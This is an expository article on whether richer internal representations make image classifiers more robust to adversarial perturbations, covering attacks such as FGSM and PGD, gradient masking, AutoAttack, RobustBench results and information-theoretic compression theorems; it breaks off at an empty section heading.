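# Whether richer internal representations make neural networks harder to fool with small perturbations

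## What adversarial examples are and what a richer representation could mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the right answer stays the same. In the textbook case, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it as a different animal after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Neural networks, the many-layered functions with adjustable weights that do most image recognition, are very easily fooled this way when their training doesn't account for such attacks.

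Some explanations of adversarial examples concern how much of its input a network keeps. To classify an image, a network turns it into an internal representation and discards much of the original. This loss might make the network easier to fool, because an attacker has to forge only the little that remains, or harder to fool, because an attacker can't exploit details that don't affect the answer. Both ideas have defenders and sound reasonable, so it helps to define the terms precisely before weighing them.

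### The definition

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define an adversarial example using a ground-truth classifier, which gives the answer a human would give. For an input $x$ that the trained classifier gets right, a second input $x'$ is an adversarial example if it lies within a set distance of $x$, the ground truth puts both in the same class, and the trained classifier gets $x'$ wrong. The ground-truth condition excludes changes that alter the correct answer. If an attacker turns a handwritten 3 into something people read as an 8, a classifier that answers 8 is right. A classifier that still answers 3 makes the opposite error, excessive invariance, which is a risk for networks that ignore too much of their input.

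The set distance is called the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Much of the work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 in that norm lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so it allows a big change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. Neither norm matches what people notice. Zhao (2026) grants this in *From Approximation to Emergence* but defends norm budgets because they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

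In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients. The gradient here gives, for each pixel value, how fast the model's error grows as that value rises. Researchers usually report a classifier's clean accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right with no attack, and its robust accuracy, the share it gets right under attacks that stay within the budget.

### The first attacks

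In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers and named them. For each image, they searched for the smallest change, in $\ell_2$ distance, that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The search succeeded on every sample for every network they studied. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced two small networks' accuracy on their training images from 100% to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either network, so the direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size.

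One of the models that Szegedy and colleagues tested bears directly on richness. It was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal code, so training encourages the code to keep information about the whole image. Fooling this classifier took a distortion of 0.086, and images built to fool the two small networks fooled it less than 3% of the time. They judged it the most resilient of their models, though not immune. This is weak evidence that richness helps, because a plain linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on its weights needed even more distortion, 0.14, despite getting 20% of the ordinary test digits wrong.

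Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the true label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. With a budget of 0.25, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images.

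### A linear classifier worked by hand

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because many small numbers add up, which requires no exotic property of deep networks.

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. In this example, some weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01.

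An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, wants to push the score down. So the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. All 3,072 contributions then point the same way:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the signs are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical size of the total grows only with the square root of their number:

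$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The attacker shifts the score about 55 times ($\sqrt{3072}$) as far as random signs typically do with changes of the same size. Suppose the image scores 0.5, which looks like a confident "cat". The attacker can flip the classification by moving each value slightly more than 4/255. With random signs, each value would typically have to move by about 0.9 to shift the score by 0.5, which is nearly the whole range from black to white.

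Training on random noise does little to protect a network against adversarial examples, for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

Real networks are not linear, but many of them are linear in patches. Petersen and Zech show that if an input sits inside a large enough patch, the distance to the nearest error is roughly

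$$\frac{|\Phi(x)|}{\|\nabla \Phi(x)\|}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the network's score. The top is the margin, how far the score is from changing sign. The bottom is the sensitivity, how steeply the score changes as the input moves. Neither of these is an amount of information. Anyone who claims that a richer representation protects a network therefore owes an account of how the richness would widen the margin or lower the sensitivity.

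### Stronger attacks, and training against them

A single step is a poor search when the loss curves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and corrects itself after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points within the budget. They restarted it 100,000 times for each of a handful of images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that PGD finds examples about as bad as any gradient-based attack can find, though they said isolated worse ones might exist.

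They then put the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack returns. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version with FGSM, which cut their network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that for larger budgets, training with FGSM makes a network robust to that one-step attack but leaves it defenceless against PGD.

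Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD at a budget of 8/255, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same kind of network with ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so the PGD training made the network partly robust but lowered its clean accuracy. These 2017 figures are now most useful for showing that weak attacks make a defence look much stronger than it is. The robust network scored 56.1% under FGSM, and 86.0% against PGD images that the attacker had computed on an ordinarily trained copy. Some defences also hide useful gradients from the attacker (gradient masking), which is one reason researchers turned to a fixed suite of strong attacks called AutoAttack.

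### Four things "richer" can mean

A classifier can be split into an encoder, which turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$ called the representation, and a final layer, which turns $z$ into a score for each class. The final layer is usually linear, so the arithmetic about cats and dogs applies to it, with the entries of $z$ in place of pixel values. But the attacker still changes the pixels, and how far a change of 8/255 moves $z$ depends on the encoder.

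"Richer" could describe such a representation in at least four ways, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others:

- More of the input survives. Someone who had only $z$ could work out more about $x$, including matters that have no bearing on the label, such as the pattern of the carpet under the cat.
- The representation holds more distinct features that do bear on the task. Ears, whiskers and body shape together give the final layer more to go on than fur texture alone.
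- More dimensions are in use. A layer may have 512 numbers while nearly all the variation lies along 20 directions. The number of directions that carry most of the variance, or most of the accuracy, is the effective dimension.
- The encoder learned from broader material: more varied images, captions as well as labels, or an objective such as filling in missing parts of a picture.

A representation can easily be rich in one of these senses but not another. An encoder that copies the pixels keeps all the information in the input but adds no new features. An encoder with fifty excellent cat-and-dog features might be useless for reconstructing the photograph. Stretching the directions along which a representation varies least, until they vary as much as the others, raises its effective dimension without adding information about the input. It also enlarges any small disturbance along those directions.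 Breadth of training describes how an encoder was produced, and whether it leads to any of the other three has to be tested by experiment.

### Measuring how much a representation keeps

The obvious tool for the first of these senses is mutual information:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of the input, or the uncertainty about which input was given, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. With eight equally likely images, the entropy is 3 bits. An encoder that outputs 0 for four of them and 1 for the other four leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the encoder gives a different output for each image, the mutual information is the full 3 bits.

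An ordinary trained network is deterministic, which makes this quantity nearly useless. If the inputs are continuous, it is infinite, because a real number has endless digits and a layer can carry them in arbitrarily fine variations of its output. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for any deep network whose inputs and outputs both vary continuously. An infinite value doesn't even mean that the layer has kept much of the input, since an encoder that copied one pixel value exactly and dropped the other 3,071 would also score infinity.

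If we treat the data as a finite list of images, the mutual information between the images and their representations is finite but constant. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Each artificial neuron applies a curve, called an activation function, to its weighted sum. If that function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, the network almost always gives every image its own representation. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the dataset, whatever the weights are. In their example with 4,096 inputs, it is 12 bits both before and after training.

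Earlier studies had nonetheless seen the figure fall during training. They had first rounded each neuron's output into bins, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the fall depended on the width of the bins. The binned figure tracks clustering, the drawing together of images of the same class. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates this with bins that are wider than the gaps between images of one class but narrower than the gaps between classes. Each class then falls into its own bin, and the estimate comes out low.

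Goldfeld and colleagues' remedy was to add random Gaussian noise to the output of each hidden layer and measure how much information about the input remained. That amount is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) likewise describes each image as a fuzzy ball in the space of representations, with information dropping as the balls overlap. On MNIST, noise of size 0.05 left the average number of validation errors at 50, the same as without noise, while noise of size 0.5 raised it to 2,200. This version of mutual information is more useful for studying robustness than the original because it compares the spacing of representations with the size of a disturbance. However, the result depends on a noise level that the researcher picks, and the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows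 exponentially with the width of the layer. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of this literature, lists other remedies, including lower bounds on the mutual information and the use of random image alterations as the source of noise.

Fisher information is a more local measure of how sharply the distribution of $z$ shifts when $x$ changes slightly. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst small perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes that distribution by about $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of a sensitivity matrix. The Fisher information is the average of that matrix over inputs. Low Fisher information therefore means almost the same thing as stability under small changes, so finding it in a robust network is weak evidence that losing information made the network robust.

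Reconstruction is the most concrete substitute. The researcher starts from an image of pure noise, adjusts it until its representation matches $z$, and compares the result with the original picture. A faithful reconstruction proves that the information was in the representation. A bad one is harder to interpret because the search may have got stuck. Terzi and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks permit good reconstructions but also have low Fisher information, so they retain a lot of information by the first measure and little by the second. Readers therefore can't assess a claim that a robust network "retains more information" without knowing which measure it refers to.

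Reversibly stretching or squeezing a representation does not change its mutual information with the input, which Goldfeld and colleagues consider an advantage of the measure. For robustness it is a drawback, because stretching turns a small change in the pixels into a large change in $z$, and even a perfect estimate of mutual information would miss this.

### The two hypotheses

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, argue that a classifier is harder to fool when it keeps more of the information in its input. They compare a classifier with a radio receiver that has to work out which message somebody sent. A receiver that uses the entire signal can tolerate a lot of interference, deliberate or not. A classifier, they argue, decides from a much smaller summary of the signal, which is why it copes well with heavy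 random noise but badly with tiny deliberate changes. Random noise spreads over all the dimensions of the input, so only a small part of it affects the few that the summary retains, while an attacker can concentrate the entire change on those few. The cat-and-dog classifier is the extreme case because it reduces 3,072 values to one score, which gives the attacker an advantage of $\sqrt{3072}$.

To make a cat's representation match a dog's, an attacker only has to change the differences that the encoder retains, and the rest of the picture can still look like a cat. If the encoder retained everything, the attacker would have to change every difference, and the result would look like a dog to people as well. A longer paper, *Trust but Verify* (2019), calls this the "feature compression" hypothesis. Xie and colleagues also derive a defence from it, which takes the classifier's label, generates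 the closest plausible input with that label, and flags the actual input if it is too far away. *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (Yi, Mudumbai and Xu, 2020) offers further support, deriving that attacks become much harder when several redundant copies of the signal are available. However, that redundancy is in the input, so an encoder cannot create it by retaining more information.

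One weakness of the hypothesis is that the final layer may not use all the information in a rich representation. Every classifier has to compress its input into a small number of scores, and the final layer can put nearly all its weight on a few entries of $z$ that small perturbations easily change.

The opposing view is that a classifier should be harder to fool if its score depends on fewer input details, because an attacker can exploit every detail that affects the score. Zhu, An and Niu (2020), in *Guess First to Enable Better Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that compressing the input more tightly improves robustness. Their method builds on the information bottleneck, a training aim that keeps information about the label and removes other information about the input. Suppose that, in the linear classifier, 3,000 of the 3,072 values belong to the background, have nothing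 to do with cats or dogs, and picked up their weights by accident in training. Setting those weights to zero cuts the attacker's largest possible shift in the score from 0.96 to about 0.023 without losing any real evidence.

But if all 3,072 values carry the same amount of evidence, dropping 3,000 of them shrinks the evidence's contribution to the score and the attacker's shift by the same proportion. The attack is no harder, and accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls because the remaining values average out ordinary noise less well.

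In this toy case, suppose a pixel's average value over cats is a distance $d$ from the midpoint between cats and dogs, and its weight has the matching sign. On average, the pixel contributes its weight times $d$ to the right answer, and the attacker can take away its weight times $\varepsilon$. If $d$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the pixel still helps under attack, so an encoder that discards it makes the classifier weaker. If $d$ is smaller, the pixel helps on clean images but hurts under attack, so discarding it helps against the attack. For a linear classifier, at least, both hypotheses can therefore be right about different parts of the same image.

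## How claims of robustness are tested

Researchers cannot check every perturbation within the budget, as they would need to do to know a network's true robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the figure exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on some of those images. Formal proofs of robustness give a lower bound, which is often far too low. A reported robust accuracy of 60% under attack therefore means at most 60%, and the true figure may be much lower if the attack was weak.

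### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a network can look robust just because its gradient is useless. One multiplication is enough to cause this. A classifier's final layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. With two classes, cat and dog, its gradient for a picture of a cat is

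$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_{\text{cat}})\,\nabla_x (z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}})$$

If the cat logit is 2 higher than the dog logit, then $1-p_{\text{cat}}$ is about 0.12, and an attacker has a usable gradient. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change which is larger, so the network classifies every image as before, and every adversarial example that fooled it still does. But the gap grows to 200, which puts the probability of "dog" at about $10^{-87}$. The 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly run on rounds a number that small to zero, and the whole gradient becomes zero. FGSM then returns the original image, so the network appears to be exactly as accurate under attack as without one.

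A network can appear robust because its gradients are uninformative to an attack, a problem called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a published CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a broader set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant made attacks on the cross-entropy loss much more effective. The network's original evaluation had avoided this problem and reported 43.17%. Another network in the same study had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under an attack that used a different loss.

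### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack targets a particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three types of ways that defences obscure gradients and found a way to overcome each.

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the defence unchanged but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Other defences run an optimisation loop before classifying, which amounts to a very deep network whose gradients vanish or explode. The attacker searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, so there is no need to differentiate through it.

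The remaining type is randomness. If a defence shifts or blurs the image at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The remedy is to attack the average over the random transformations $t$, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

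At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for, say, 20 random draws and moves along the average gradient. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without formal proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and one of them was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

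Researchers responded by running adaptive attacks on their own defences. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined several defences that had been tested this way. According to Croce and colleagues, new adaptive attacks still broke many of them, which suggests that the people who build a defence may not be the best people to test it.

### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and two defences that faced different attacks are hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore put together AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

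- The first is a version of PGD that climbs the cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best image so far.
- The second uses the same search with a loss that divides the gap between two logits by another gap between logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes nothing here, because the factor cancels. This attack aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that the network considers likeliest.
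- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, instead of the highest loss within a budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It changes the image at random, up to 5,000 times, and keeps changes that help.

In AutoAttack, a set of four attacks introduced by Croce and Hein, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the one exception, it was 0.03 points higher than reported, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of its own attack.

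AutoAttack still misses some adversarial examples. It targets only nine wrong classes, which can leave out the easiest one on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) ranks the wrong classes by the logit gap divided by the size of the gap's gradient, which is again the ratio of margin to sensitivity. On one image, its attack succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. Large errors in measured robustness are more likely with unusual defences than with strong, conventional networks, for which the difference can be tiny. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, the attack lowered the score of the best network for CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, from 42.67% to 42.66%.

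### RobustBench and its current leaders

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack, and they restrict which models can enter to keep its scores reliable. A model's gradients with respect to the input must be generally non-zero, its output must be deterministic, and it must classify without running an optimisation loop.

Randomness in a defence complicates testing even with EOT. The same image can get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy no longer has quite the same meaning, and noisy gradients weaken standard attacks. Croce and colleagues grant that randomness can sometimes improve robustness and even allow it to be proved, but they exclude randomised defences because they know of no standard test that works across them. If a defence contains an optimisation loop, its gradients are hard to compute or take a great deal of computation, and attackers usually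 have to design a loss by hand for each such defence.

These rules matter for richer representations because some defences that model the whole input use randomness or loops. One example is diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) re-tested a defence that classifies images from the internal representations of a frozen diffusion model. Its robust accuracy dropped substantially when they averaged gradients over its randomness.

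AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies the rules. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. The gradient-free Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that drop, although an attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one without. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random restarts, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result.

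In April 2026, RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was a large convolutional network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.14% and 44.04%, and an ordinarily trained network scored 94.78% and 0%. For ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the May 2026 list from Croce and colleagues ranked MIMIR Swin-L first, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. The competitive models on these lists all rely on adversarial training, so a defence that matched them without it would be a major result.

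### The multi-resolution ensemble

A defence built on internal representations, proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), seemed to work. It was based on an observation about how attacks affect different layers of a network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, on the frozen activations of each layer of a 152-layer image classifier, then attacked the network's final output. When the attack made the network classify a picture of a dog as "car", the probes on the early and middle layers still classified it as a dog, and only those on the last few layers were wrong. When they attacked a middle layer instead, accuracy at that layer fell to zero, but the early and late layers remained fairly accurate.

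This suggests letting all the layers vote, so that the decision draws on a richer set of features. Their defence has three parts:

- The network receives four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour.
- Probes on several layers each score every class.
- A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and finally takes something like the third-highest remaining score for each class. Pushing a single layer very hard therefore gains an attacker little.

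Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. Without adversarial training, a combination of three networks had an accuracy under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, when the best published figures were about 74% and 43%. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 figures came from 128 images, so they have a standard error of about 4 percentage points from sampling alone.

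They had another reason for confidence. When they changed an image to raise its score for some class, the changes looked to people like features of that class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. They proposed that a model will be robust if its adversarial perturbations typically make sense to people.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and looked for gradient masking. The loss around an image was full of spikes, but became much smoother when they held the randomness fixed. They also tested the attack itself by replacing the network's final layer with one trained so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

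CrossMax was a large part of the problem. As Fort and Lakshminarayanan had pointed out, the layer that supplies the deciding score keeps changing as the attacker pushes on it. That was meant to frustrate attackers, but it also frustrates gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial images against this easier model, and fed them to the real one. They then averaged gradients over the randomness, and finally added more steps, more averaging and a different loss. Robust accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 fell as follows:

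| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second adaptive attack lowered the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. The models attacked were not the exact ones behind the headline scores, because those larger combinations were never released. But every technique in the attack already existed, and AutoAttack had overstated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 50 points.

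A simpler explanation for the layer experiment is that the middle layers withstood an attack on the final output because the attack wasn't designed to fool them. Once the layers vote on the output, an attacker has reason to target them too, and a single small perturbation can usually fool enough of them to change the result.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation reported even lower figures, but Fort found a bug that had let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and scored them with a separate program.

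Meaningful-looking gradients were poor evidence of robustness here, even though robust models often have them. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also combined interpretable perturbations with modest robustness. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still uses gradients to estimate robustness, scoring models by how well their gradients line up with the edges in an image. Without using any known robustness figures, the score ordered pairs of models the same way as strong attacks about 84% of the time. It could help sort a large collection of models, but it can't establish that a new defence is robust, because that defence may be an exception.

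### What a claim about representations must pass

A robustness claim has to be tested with a white-box attack on the whole system, from the input pixels through the encoder to the final decision, including any voting, noise or clean-up step. If part of the defence blocks the gradient, the attacker has to work around it. It isn't enough to reuse images made to fool a different network, or to show that an inner layer's activations change little when the attack targets something else.

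Networks compared for robustness must also have similar clean accuracy. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture can't be fooled on pictures of cats, but it gets only a tenth of CIFAR-10 right. One network on RobustBench has 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy, so it keeps 73% of its correct answers under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues keeps only about half, but it classifies more images correctly both with and without an attack. Clean accuracy matters particularly for encoders that discard a lot of information, because they may be stable only because they are bad at telling classes apart.

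The baseline should have the same architecture, training data and amount of adversarial training, and differ only in its representation. MeanSparse, for example, is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's features around their average. Added to RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, an apparent small gain from discarding information. An attack adapted to the add-on brought the score down to 73.10%, slightly below the same network without it. If the baseline had been an ordinarily trained network, which scores zero, MeanSparse would have looked highly effective.

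Finally, accuracy should fall to near zero as the budget grows. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier can then get at most a tenth of a balanced ten-class test right, and a competent attacker can lower accuracy further. If measured accuracy stays well above a tenth, the attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign, as well as one-step attacks that beat many-step ones and random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. But a defence can pass the large-budget test and still mask its gradients at small budgets. When attackers could change the picture freely, they produced clear, recognisable images against the multi-resolution ensemble, yet AutoAttack still badly overestimated the ensemble's robustness at 8/255.

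## What has been proved about discarded information and merged features

A proof that a classifier is fragile doesn't depend on the strength of anyone's attack, so it avoids the main weakness of measured robustness. But researchers can usually prove such results only for small networks and artificial data. Theorems support both hypotheses, and they are compatible because they concern different kinds of discarded information.

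### The feature compression theorem

Xie and colleagues base their hypothesis on a model of how inputs arise. Someone speaks a sentence, the label, with a certain pitch, accent and loudness. Together these determine a clean signal of $N$ numbers, called a codeword. Each label has many codewords, one for every way of saying the sentence. Xie and colleagues assume that codewords with different labels are at least $2r_0$ apart in $\ell_2$ distance. An ideal classifier picks the label of the nearest codeword, so fooling it on a clean signal takes a perturbation of length at least $r_0$.

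In the classifier they analyse, an encoder reduces the $N$ numbers to a much smaller set of $M$ numbers, and a decision rule picks the label from those. They assume the encoder keeps the classes apart, so the label of a clean signal can still be recovered from the $M$ numbers. Any fragility must then come from losing information that the classifier didn't strictly need to label clean signals.

In their main theorem, the encoder multiplies the input by an $M \times N$ matrix $A$, whose entries are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution. An attacker wants the classifier to mistake a signal $x$ for a codeword $c$ with a different label. Turning $x$ into $c$ would certainly work, but the attacker only needs a perturbation $w$ for which $A(x+w) = Ac$. The shortest one is

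$$w = P(c - x)$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the $M$-dimensional subspace that $A$ responds to. The rest of the difference between $x$ and $c$ lies in directions that $A$ ignores, so the attacker can skip it.

The remaining step is to find the length of $w$. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a randomly pointing vector onto a fixed one. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its $N$ squared coordinates, and if the vector points in a random direction, each coordinate contributes $1/N$ of the total on average. The subspace captures $M$ of them, so

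$$\|w\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}\;\|c - x\|$$

The full theorem also subtracts a tolerance $r$, because the attacker only has to get close to the compressed codeword.

An MNIST classifier turns 784 pixel values into 10 scores, and $\sqrt{10/784}$ is about 0.11. If the compression were random, an attacker would have to cover only about a ninth of the distance to the other class. But the theorem is informative only when $M$ is large. The probability that the attacker needs more than $\sqrt{1+\eta}$ times the estimated length is at most $e^{-M\eta^2/12}$, for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $M = 10$ and $\eta = 0.5$, this bound is 81%, which is too weak to be useful. Lowering the bound to 1% takes an $M$ of about 220. The bound is loose, and in a random projection to 10 dimensions the fraction of the distance usually lies between about 0.08 and 0.14. The bigger problem is that a trained network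 is not a random projection, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that linear compression may not be a reasonable model of practical systems.

The theorem also implies that, if the tolerance $r$ is small, the compressed classifier can withstand random noise almost as long as the distance between the classes, but not a deliberate change a ninth as long. *Trust but Verify* proves a similar result for non-linear encoders. Near any input, a smooth encoder behaves like a matrix, and the worst perturbation points in the direction that this matrix stretches most. On average, only $M/N$ of a random perturbation's squared length lies in directions that affect the output, and the matrix stretches none of these directions more than it stretches the worst perturbation. The worst perturbation therefore changes the representation at least $\sqrt{N/M}$ times as much as an average random one, or 8.9 times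 for MNIST.

The detection method that Xie and colleagues derived from their hypothesis also has a guarantee: given a perfect model of the codewords, it flags every successful attack up to a length set by the distance between classes. They tested a simple version on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, using recordings of ten sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities*. An attack made DeepSpeech transcribe every recording as "he travels the fastest who travels alone". A text-to-speech program then read the transcript aloud, and the detector compared the result with the recording. It caught all ten attacks, but it also found a poor match for some untouched recordings that DeepSpeech had transcribed badly. The experiment is weak evidence for the defence because the attacks targeted only DeepSpeech and weren't designed to fool the detector, and it doesn't test the compression theorem.

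### Compression that does no harm

The ratio $\sqrt{N/M}$ compares the worst perturbation with a random one. It does not measure fragility, because even an excellent classifier can have a large gap between the two. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already reported a gap proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ for linear classifiers, where $d$ is the number of input values. If there are two classes with one codeword each, the ideal classifier is linear and has the same gap, even though no classifier is more robust.

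The theorem about shrinking distances does concern fragility, but it depends on the compression being random. With two codewords, an encoder could keep a single number, the input's position along the line between them. The classes differ only along that line, so the projection preserves the distance between them, and an attacker has to move the input as far as before. Projecting onto a random direction in 784 dimensions would typically shrink that distance to about 1/28 of its original length.

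Non-linear encoders can do the same for classes with many codewords. One such encoder computes the distance from the input to the nearest codeword of each label. For MNIST, this reduces 784 numbers to 10, and choosing the label with the smallest distance gives exactly the ideal classifier. A perturbation of length $\ell$ can change each distance by at most $\ell$, so fooling the classifier on a clean image still takes a perturbation of length $r_0$, even though the encoder discards nearly everything about the image.

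The number of dimensions discarded therefore can't explain fragility by itself. An encoder does harm when it discards directions in which the classes differ. A linear encoder with few outputs may be unable to avoid this if each label has many codewords, because the classes then differ in many directions. Computing the distance to every class, however, requires a good model of every class, which is much harder to build than an ordinary classifier.

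### The later version of the hypothesis

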